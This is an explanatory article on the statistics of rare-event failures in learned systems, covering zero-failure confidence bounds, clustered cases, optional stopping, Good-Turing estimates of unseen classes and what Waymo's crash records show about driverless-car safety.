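# Rare and Unfamiliar Events in Learned Systems: Failures over Long Operation and How Much Evidence Confidence Needs

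## What are rare-event failures, and why is confidence about them hard to earn?

A rare-event failure is an error that a system makes in a kind of situation it seldom encounters. These failures matter for any system that runs for a long time, because a situation too rare to appear in testing may still occur many times over years of use. They are a particular problem for learned systems, such as medical scan classifiers, driverless car software and language models. Developers fit the behaviour of these systems to data instead of writing it by hand. Nearly all of that data comes from common situations, so it includes few of the dangerous ones, which are mostly uncommon.

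Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argued that safety-critical events on the road are so improbable that most of the available data contain little information about them, and that the amount of data needed grows steeply as the events become rarer. They see the same pattern in the diagnosis of rare diseases and the testing of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a language model may give only safe answers in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests. This can happen even if the model is unchanged, because more requests give it more chances to fail.

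### A system that handles 1,000 cases a day

A case is one occasion on which the system must act or predict, such as a trip, a query or a classification. An event class is a set of situations that call for the same response, such as encounters with a stopped school bus or a flooded road. Flooded roads were behind a recall of 3,791 driverless taxis, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Exposure is the number of cases, miles or hours over which a failure could have appeared.

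Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day for ten years, 3.65 million in all, and one class of event, such as flooded roads, occurs once in 100,000 cases. If each case independently has probability p of belonging to the class, then n cases will contain np such events on average. The chance that they contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ for small p.

| Time in operation | Cases | Expected flooded roads | Chance of having met none |
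|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 100 days | 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 year | 365,000 | 3.65 | 2.6% |
| 10 years | 3,650,000 | 36.5 | practically zero |

The operator should therefore expect about 36 flooded roads over the system's life, and will most likely meet none in the first month. A system that fails on every flooded road still has a 74% chance of getting through that month without such a failure, compared with 100% for a system that never fails on them. A month without such a failure is therefore very weak evidence of which one the operator has.

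Assuming that flooded roads occur independently is optimistic, because a storm can flood many roads at once. If the same number of flooded roads comes in batches of ten, the chance of encountering none rises to 97% for the first 30 days and to 69% for the first year.

### Why average accuracy does not show the problem

Accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right. A system that fails on every flooded road and handles everything else perfectly has an accuracy of 99.999%. A more realistic system might also fail in 1% of ordinary cases. Over ten years, it would make about 36,500 ordinary errors and about 36 on flooded roads. Fixing the flooded-road failures completely would raise its accuracy by a thousandth of a percentage point. On a test of 10,000 cases, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, a hundred times as much, and the test has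 less than one chance in ten of containing a flooded road. Even over the full 3.65 million cases, chance variation in the measured accuracy would be about five times as large as the improvement from the fix.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a study of software that reads financial documents, includes a short proof of the general point. The proof applies to any weighted average of several scores, one of which is critical and has weight w. System A gets full marks on everything except the critical score, where it gets zero, so its average is 1 − w. System B gets the same mark b on everything, with b above zero but below 1 − w. A has the higher average, although B is better on the critical score. If the critical score is accuracy on flooded roads, w is 1/100,000, so B could be right in 99.9% of cases of every kind and still rank below A.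 Over ten years B would make about 3,650 errors, almost certainly none of them on a flooded road, while A would make about 36, all on flooded roads. An operator's choice between them should depend on how much harm each kind of error does, which average accuracy does not measure. The study recommends using a composite score only to rank systems that have already met the safety requirement.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) looked for unrecognised subsets within collections of medical images and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. The overall figures hid these differences because they mostly reflected performance on larger subsets. Low prevalence was one feature of the subsets with poor performance, often combined with poor labels, subtle visual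 signs or misleading correlations.

Reporting accuracy separately for each subset keeps common cases from masking failures on rare ones. Studies that do this often find the worst group far below the average, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), though the standard leaderboards rarely include such figures. Separate reporting doesn't add cases, however, and the flooded-road subset would have only three or four after a year. Someone also has to think of flooded roads before that subset can be defined.

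### Too rare, never seen, or changed

Engineers often speak of a "long tail" of unusual situations. As Liu and Feng point out, the phrase has no clear definition, and it covers at least three different problems.

In the mildest case, the operator knows the class of event but has too few examples of it. The records contain four flooded roads, and the system handled three of them properly, so its true success rate on flooded roads could be anything from poor to excellent. More exposure would eventually settle the question, but it adds only one new example every hundred days.

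Or the class may be absent from the records, and perhaps nobody has thought of it. Researchers in image recognition call the appearance of classes that were absent from training "semantic shift" (*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). A classifier that must choose among its known classes will get these cases wrong, because the right answer is not among its options. Nobody can compute a failure rate for such a class, because there are no failures or cases to count. Each unseen class may be rare, but there may be many of them. A thousand classes, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, would together make up one case in a hundred, or ten a day in a system that handles 1,000 cases a day. After 30 days, about 740 of the thousand would still not have occurred.

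A familiar class can also change. The records may then hold thousands of examples that describe earlier conditions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, distinguishes label shift, in which classes become more or less common but look the same, from concept shift, in which the relation between an input and its correct label changes. A driverless fleet that moves to a wetter city might meet flooded roads ten times as often, which is label shift. If the operator replaces its cars with lower ones, water that used to be passable no longer is, which is concept shift. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct labels stay the same; *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives changes in contrast and brightness as an example. Usage varies, and the same work illustrates label shift with the addition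 of a new class, which others would call semantic shift.

A case is out-of-distribution if it is unlike those developers used to train or test the system. Unseen classes are out-of-distribution, and so are many classes that have changed. A rare event isn't necessarily out-of-distribution, because the fifth flooded road may look just like the other four. Whether an event counts as unprecedented, rare or ordinary also depends on how narrowly people define the classes. A flooded underpass at night with a stalled lorry in it is unprecedented if classed by that full description, rare if classed as a flooded road, and ordinary if classed as an obstruction.

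### Chance and ignorance

Suppose someone has tossed one coin 10,000 times and counted about 5,000 heads, while nobody has ever tossed a second coin, which may be biased. A sensible probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both coins, for the first because a long record supports it and for the second because nothing favours either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses a similar pair and notes that new evidence affects the two beliefs differently. One more head should barely change an opinion about the first coin, but may change an opinion about the second a good deal.

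Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes the point with a fair coin: no number of past tosses can move the probability of heads on the next one away from 50%. But the 10,000 tosses do give a good estimate of the coin's bias, with a standard error of half a percentage point. That error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it would take another 30,000.

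Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give a purer example of ignorance, the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili is as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can remove the uncertainty by looking the word up in a dictionary.

*It's all in your head* (2026) holds that a probability always expresses a rational degree of belief, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the source may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide immediately. But they argue that a decision maker can often decline, wait or look for more information, and then it matters a great deal whether more information would help. A driverless car that can stop and call for a human is in that position, and so is an engineer who can flood a test track to collect more data.

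The system that handles 1,000 cases a day involves both kinds of uncertainty. Even if its operator knew the exact rate of flooded roads, the system would still have a 1% chance of meeting one on any given day. After only 30 days without one, the operator doesn't know the rate or how the system will handle a flooded road.

The line between chance and ignorance can move, though. A weather forecast would turn part of that daily 1% from chance into something the operator can find out. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same argument about coins. Anyone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict its fall better than chance, so the division between chance and ignorance holds only within a given model of the situation. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds ontological uncertainty, which is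 doubt about whether the analysis uses adequate variables and categories. For example, a tally sheet with columns for heads and tails has no place for a coin that lands on its edge. Event classes that nobody has listed create this kind of doubt, and counting more events in the listed classes does not remove it.

### What "confidence" can mean

"Confidence" can mean a model's score, a person's belief or a property of a statistical method. These can differ widely for the same system.

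A confidence score is the probability that a model attaches to its own output. For language models, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three candidates: the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that the score does not depend on the answer's length. These measures can differ widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that small language models answered only 16% to 29% of questions correctly on a hard ten-choice test. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities on the same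 questions.

A model can give a high confidence score without relevant data to support it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that an image classifier mislabelled, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty and the other as a stone wall with 88%. A model's scores are trustworthy in general if the model is calibrated, meaning that a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families and found no calibration results in any of them.

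Such results would be of limited use for rare events, because calibration, like accuracy, describes a whole population of cases. A model that gives every answer a score of 99% and is right 99% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it may still give a wrong answer a score of 99% on every flooded road.

A degree of belief belongs to a person, and the standard theory represents it as a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability and changes as evidence arrives. An engineer judging whether the system will cope with its next flooded road can use the model's score, but also test results, the physics of water and brakes, and experience with earlier versions. After 30 days without a flood, the model's score might be 99% while a reasonable engineer's degree of belief is much lower.

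A 95% upper bound on a failure rate is the highest rate that the data do not rule out at that confidence level. The 95% describes the method, which gives a correct bound 95% of the time over many valid applications. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the percentage describes the long run of intervals and no single one of them, so it is not the probability that a particular bound is right. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value. To get from the bound to a degree of belief, an engineer also has to say which failure rates were plausible before seeing any data. The 95% holds only if the method's assumptions do, including the assumption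 that future cases will resemble those already counted.

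## How much does a given number of observations show?

Suppose a system has handled n cases without a failure. If each case independently fails with probability p, the chance of n clean cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After a clean record, the bound falls below the true rate only if that rate is high enough that clean records occur less than 5% of the time, so the method errs less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and note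 that it is reasonably accurate even for 20 cases, where it gives 15% and the exact bound is 14%. The 3 in 3/n becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 2.3 for 90%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free cases needed (95%) | Time at 1,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 days |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 8.2 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 8,200 years |

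The RAND Corporation's mileage figures for driverless cars come from the same arithmetic. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that software that must fail less than once in a billion runs needs three billion test runs, unless the tester can prove part of the program correct and sample only the rest.

Eypasch and colleagues wanted surgeons to apply the rule to their own results. They applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient was reported to have died or lost a limb from a major vascular injury. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%. Smaller series had higher bounds because they included fewer operations, not necessarily because the operations were more dangerous.

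An upper bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. Drug-safety guidance tells companies to use the upper bound 3/n when they assign a frequency to a side effect that appeared only after the drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make some side effects look more common than they are.

Ruling out a failure rate also does little to distinguish it from slightly lower ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the evidence in a test result by comparing how probable the result is under two candidate rates. AdvBench is a set of 520 prompts that try to draw harmful answers from language models. A clean run, meaning one with no failures, is 0.77 times as probable if the model fails once in 1,000 prompts as if it fails once in 2,000. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely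 would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. A tester needs 92,097 clean prompts, about three times the number in the table, to shift the odds a hundredfold from a rate of 1 in 10,000 towards half that rate. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

Seeing a single failure can still favour the lower of two candidate failure rates. If the candidates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, then 520 prompts should produce about five failures at the higher rate and about three at the lower, so seeing only one favours the lower rate.

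### When some failures occur

The same reasoning works with k failures in n cases. The upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. For one failure, the equation is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

and each further failure adds another term. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which software computes as the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For three million cases it gives the following figures.

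| Failures in 3 million cases | Observed rate per million | Upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 33 | 39 |

One failure raises the bound by more than half. After a hundred failures, the bound is only 18% above the observed rate.

Statisticians call the method exact because its coverage is at least 95% for every sample size and every true rate. Coverage is often higher than 95%, so the bounds tend to be somewhat wide, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes. The textbook alternative, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, fails for rare events. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only zero.

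*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson bound to decide whether a buyer should accept a control system whose internals the vendor keeps secret. To show at 90% confidence that such a system fails in at most 5% of trials, a tester needs 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail, or 2,275 if a hundred fail. The observed failure rate in the last case is 4.4%. A short test can be passed only with an observed rate well below 5%, so a system that is only slightly better than the requirement needs a long test.

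### Precision depends on the number of events

A tester may want to know what the rate is, and not only that it lies below some limit. The number of rare events in a long record varies by about the square root of its average. If the tester has counted k events, the relative standard error is therefore about 1/√k, and the 95% margin is about 1.96/√k. For a margin of ±20%,

k = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 events.

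The number of cases does not appear in this formula, so 96 failures in 9,600 cases and 96 failures in 96 million cases give equally precise estimates, relative to the rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a sample-size formula that agrees. Estimating a rate p to within a margin of d requires n ≥ (1.96/d)² p cases. If d is a fifth of p, n comes to 96/p, which is enough cases to expect 96 failures. Measuring a rate to within 20% therefore takes 32 times as many cases as ruling it out with a record of no failures. For a rate of 1 in a million, the system that handles 1,000 cases a day would need 263 years to reach that 20% margin. A margin of ±10% takes 384 failures and four times as long.

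The operator can expect about 36 flooded roads in ten years, so even a decade of records would give their frequency only to within about a third.

Comparing two versions of a system takes many observations for the same reason. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. These should produce about 37 failures in one version and 18 in the other. If the rates were 1 in a million and 1 in 2 million, each version would need about 37 million cases, or a century of operation.

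### A clean record in the running example

Suppose the operator's system has now run for a little over eight years and handled three million cases without a failure of any kind. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is then 1 in a million. At that rate, the 3.65 million cases of the next ten years would bring 3.65 failures on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e⁻³·⁶⁵, or 97%. A system can therefore run for eight years without failing and still be very likely to fail in the next ten.

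The true rate may well be far lower than the bound. How much weight to give the rates between zero and the bound depends on prior beliefs, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues for including those beliefs in the calculation. If an operator relies on the record alone, being 95% confident that a future period has at least a 95% chance of being failure-free takes a clean record about 58 times as long as that period (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4), or 584 years for a ten-year period.

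Suppose a system has met 36 flooded roads and handled every one correctly. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate per flooded road is 1 − 0.05^(1/36), or 8%. The millions of dry roads in the same record do not lower this bound unless the operator has reason to think that handling dry roads well makes a system good at handling flooded ones.

A low overall bound can hide such failures, just as average accuracy can. A system that fails on one flooded road in ten and never fails elsewhere has an overall failure rate of 1 in a million. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that must detect people on the track whatever their skin colour, and concludes that the tester must establish the bound for each group separately. Showing that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flooded roads would take 2,995 encounters without a failure, and the operator would need about 820 years to collect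 them.

If the operator computes a separate 95% bound for each of 20 event classes, at least one may well be too low, since each has up to a 5% chance of being so. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the 5% by the number of bounds. GS and colleagues use it for the nine noise settings in which they test each system. With 20 classes and 36 clean encounters in each, the correction raises the bound for every class from 8% to 15%.

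Combining bounds from separate groups can overstate the risk. Suppose 1,000 cases without a failure are split into ten equal groups. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% for each group of 100, so the average of the ten bounds is also 3%, but the bound for all 1,000 cases together is 0.3%. If every group really had a failure rate of 3%, seeing no failures in any of them would be extremely unlikely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* counts this accumulated overestimate among the main shortcomings of the rule of three.

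### Clustered cases

Every figure so far assumes that the cases are independent, so that knowing the outcome of one does not change the odds for another, and that they come from the same mix of situations as the cases to which the operator will apply the bound. Kaur argues that the mix matters because a system that fails only on a kind of input that is very rare in the test and very common in use may well pass the test without a failure, and the bound then puts no limit on failures in use.

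Independence fails when cases come in groups that resemble each other, such as the trips made during one storm or the questions written from one template. The usual measure of resemblance is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers, and 1 if they all have the same outcome. For groups of m cases, the design effect is

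1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of cases by it gives the effective sample size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. The width of an interval grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes the interval about 22% wider.

Design effects in tests of language models can be much larger than that. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put each of 120 prompts to four models five times, producing 2,400 responses, 20 per prompt. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, so the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258, or 5.9, and the 2,400 responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.9. Its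 design effect is about 40 and its effective sample size about 130. At an accuracy of 75%, accounting for this clustering raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

The operator's 36 flooded roads might have come from four storms, with nine roads in each. If the light, rain and water depth are so similar within a storm that the system handles all nine roads alike, ρ is 1, the design effect is 9 and the operator has only four independent observations. The upper bound rises from 8% to 53%.

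For cases between these extremes, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from group to group. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which is defined for a whole number of independent trials. For groups of ten with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so using the effective sample size would raise the zero-failure bound from 3/n to 5.7/n. The beta-binomial model raises it to about 4.3/n.

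The right value of ρ is also hard to find. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports an experiment with documents in which the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median, but about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A correlation measured on ordinary errors may therefore be wrong for rare failures. A record without failures contains no data on how failures cluster, so the operator has to assume a value for ρ or argue for an upper limit.

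### Checking until the record looks good

The Clopper-Pearson bound holds when the tester fixes the number of cases in advance. In practice, people look at the results as they arrive and often stop when they like what they see.

Suppose the requirement is a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which calls for 2,995 clean cases. Whenever the system fails, the tester starts the count again. A system that fails exactly once in 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of completing the run from any given start, so it will complete one sooner or later. On average this takes about 19,000 cases, or 19 days at 1,000 cases a day. The tester can then report 2,995 consecutive clean cases, truthfully, about a system that does not meet the requirement. (If engineers repaired a fault before the count began again, there is a better case for ignoring the earlier failures, because the repaired system is a different one.)

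Extending a test is a milder form of the same mistake, and it looks much more reasonable. GS and colleagues suggest adding trials only while a system still has a realistic prospect of passing. Using their figures, a tester might follow this advice by running 45 trials, extending to 77 if there is a failure, then to 105 and to 132, and accepting the system as soon as its failures are few enough for the number of trials. If the true failure rate is 5%, the system has a 10% chance of passing at the first stage, which is the intended limit at 90% confidence. Its chance of passing at one of the four stages is 20%, and adding more stages raises it further.

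Ray and Thakkar use a confidence sequence to deal with this. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one sample size chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for every sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The tester can therefore check the results after every case and stop for any reason, because the interval at the stopping point is one of the series.

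A crude method is to allow a 2.5% chance of error at the first look, 1.25% at the second, and half as much at each later look as at the one before, so that the total never exceeds 5%. If the system has no failures at the first look, the tester then needs 3.7/p cases instead of 3/p to show that the failure rate is below p, or 23% more. Confidence sequences spread the allowance over all sample sizes more efficiently, and Ray and Thakkar expect them to multiply the number of cases by only a small factor. That increase seems acceptable for operational data, which is collected without a planned stopping point.

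### Classes never seen

An operator has no count to use in a bound for event classes that have not yet occurred, but can still estimate their total probability, called the missing mass. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953.

Imagine removing one case from a record of n cases and asking whether its class appears anywhere in the rest. It doesn't if, and only if, the class occurred exactly once in the full record. If Φ₁ is the number of classes that occurred exactly once, then Φ₁ of the n cases would have been new to a record made up of the other n − 1. So the estimated probability that the next case belongs to an unseen class is

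Φ₁ / n.

If class i has probability pᵢ, it is absent from n − 1 cases with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected missing mass after n − 1 cases is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all classes. The class occurs exactly once in n cases with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all classes and dividing by n gives the same expression. The estimate, which is the number of classes seen exactly once divided by n, therefore equals the missing mass after n − 1 cases on average. The expected missing mass after n cases differs from this by less than 1/n.

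In the earlier example of a thousand rare classes, about 222 will have occurred exactly once after the first 30 days and 30,000 cases. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of cases that come from classes not yet seen is therefore 222/30,000, or 0.74%, which is about seven cases a day. The true share is also 0.74%, since about 741 classes, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, have yet to occur. The operator can compute the estimate without knowing how many classes there are or how common they are. The estimate varies by chance, in this example by about 0.11 percentage points either way at the 95% level. After a year, about 95 classes will have occurred exactly once, and the estimate falls to 0.026%, or about one case every four days.

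A class can be missing from the observations even when the estimate is zero. A single class with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of not appearing in 30,000 cases, the same chance as a failure with that frequency.

If the classes are so narrow that every case is in its own class, the estimated missing mass is 100%. Clustering also distorts the estimate. A storm that floods ten roads adds ten flooded roads to the record, so flooded roads do not count as a class seen only once, even though the operator has met only one storm. Dividing the number of classes that occurred on only one day by the number of days would estimate how many new classes will appear the next day, and a storm would distort this estimate less.

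The missing mass measures how often unfamiliar cases occur, but not how dangerous they are or how the system will handle them. A developer who assumes the system fails on every unfamiliar case can add the missing mass to the failure rate. In the example, this would mean seven failures a day after the first month, which is far too pessimistic if most new classes resemble old ones.

### How far ahead the record reaches

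If the mix of cases stays the same, the operator can use the missing mass to predict how many future cases will belong to classes absent from the first month. About 27,000 of the 3.62 million cases remaining in the ten years should belong to such classes. An engineer who has to prepare a response to each class would also want to know how many different classes those cases will represent, which is much harder to predict.

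In the 1950s Good and Toulmin found an estimate for the number of new classes in a further period t times as long as the record. If Φ₂ classes have occurred exactly twice, Φ₃ exactly three times and so on, the estimate is

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

For a second month, t is 1, and the typical counts in the example correctly give 222 − 33 + 3, or 192 new classes. For the rest of the first year, t is about 11, and the formula becomes useless because each class that has occurred exactly three times adds t³, or nearly 1,400, to the estimate. Having one more or one fewer such class by chance changes the prediction by more than the total number of rare classes.

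*Optimal prediction of the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) showed how to control the later terms and how far ahead the resulting predictions can reach. Its estimators are provably accurate for periods up to some multiple of the record's length. That multiple grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, and no method can do better without further assumptions about the classes. The theorem gives the multiple's rate of growth, not its exact value, but logarithms grow slowly. The natural logarithm of 30,000 is about 10, and a record a hundred times as long would raise it only to about 15. The rest of the ten years is about 120 times as long as the first month, so a month's record is a poor basis for predicting how many new classes the system will meet over its life. After a year, the remaining time is only nine times as long as the record, and a prediction is much more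 reasonable, provided that the world keeps producing the same classes at the same rates.

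## What has the record of driverless cars shown so far?

By 2015 driverless cars had driven far too few miles to support any conclusion about deaths. The 55 test cars in Google's project, later renamed Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles since 2009. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how many miles would be enough. Its benchmark was the US death rate for 2013, when 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles.

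| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row again uses the rule of three. The calculations treat every mile as an independent trial with the same chance of failure, and they assume the human rate is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock point out that the human rate changes over time (it was 1.73 in 1994) and that allowing for this uncertainty would raise the required mileages. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish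 safety by test-driving alone before the public began using the cars.

Waymo has since collected many of its miles by carrying passengers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's published safety data. Waymo (2026) put the pace that month at more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take about another 41 years.

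### Crashes and injuries

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires from operators of driverless cars. It includes crashes regardless of fault. For comparison, it uses police crash records and mileage data for human drivers in the same counties, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

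| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Even a count as small as three is enough to show a large reduction when the expected number is 58. The 95% upper bound for a count of three is 7.8, so if the benchmark is right, the data rule out any reduction smaller than about 87%. Kalra and Paddock estimated that billions of miles would be needed because they were looking for a 20% improvement in a much rarer outcome.

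The benchmark has some weaknesses. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because people fail to report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the figure for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so they represent average rather than careful driving. The available mileage data are not sufficient to adjust for time of day, and the cities get little or no snow. Waymo excludes freeways because it has few freeway miles, and it pools the results of all its software versions.

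None of this seems likely to account for a difference of 82% or more. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) noted that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with 169 expected for human drivers, and these made up nearly half of all their injury crashes.

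The evidence also varies widely between cities. The last column of the next table gives the chance of seeing so few serious crashes if the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers.

| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected | Serious crashes observed | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.08% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | practically zero |
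| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for each of the last three cities. This is strong evidence that it is safer than human drivers in Los Angeles, but weak evidence in Atlanta. In June, Waymo called Atlanta a clear illustration of its consistent performance. It had driven 5.4 million miles there by the end of March without a serious crash, and human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. But a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result (e⁻¹·²).

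Three more months without a serious crash have lowered that chance to 15%. The upper bound on Atlanta's serious-crash rate is still nearly 60% above the human rate, and it would take about 13.6 million miles without a serious crash to bring it down to that rate. Crashes causing any injury provide better evidence from Atlanta, with about 7 recorded and 56 expected. Someone who expects Atlanta to resemble the other cities can also use their records.

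### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. It counts fatal crashes in its "serious injury or worse" category, which covers any crash where the police report shows that someone involved, in any vehicle or on foot, died or suffered an incapacitating injury. So between zero and three of the crashes counted through June were fatal.

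The category does not cover every death connected with a Waymo car. To match police data, Waymo excludes crashes in which its car made no contact or was parked in a proper space. It marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time.

If none of the three crashes was fatal, the upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes is 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the benchmark that Kalra and Paddock used. If one was fatal, the bound is 1.7, and if all three were, it is 2.9. The comparison is rough because the national benchmark includes motorcycles, lorries and every kind of road. The benchmark also counts each death once against the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas the Waymo rate counts the whole of a two-car collision against the Waymo car's miles.

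The data therefore do not yet show that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Their much lower rate of serious crashes makes this plausible, but the inference assumes that a similar share of serious crashes is fatal for both, and three crashes are too few to check that. Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

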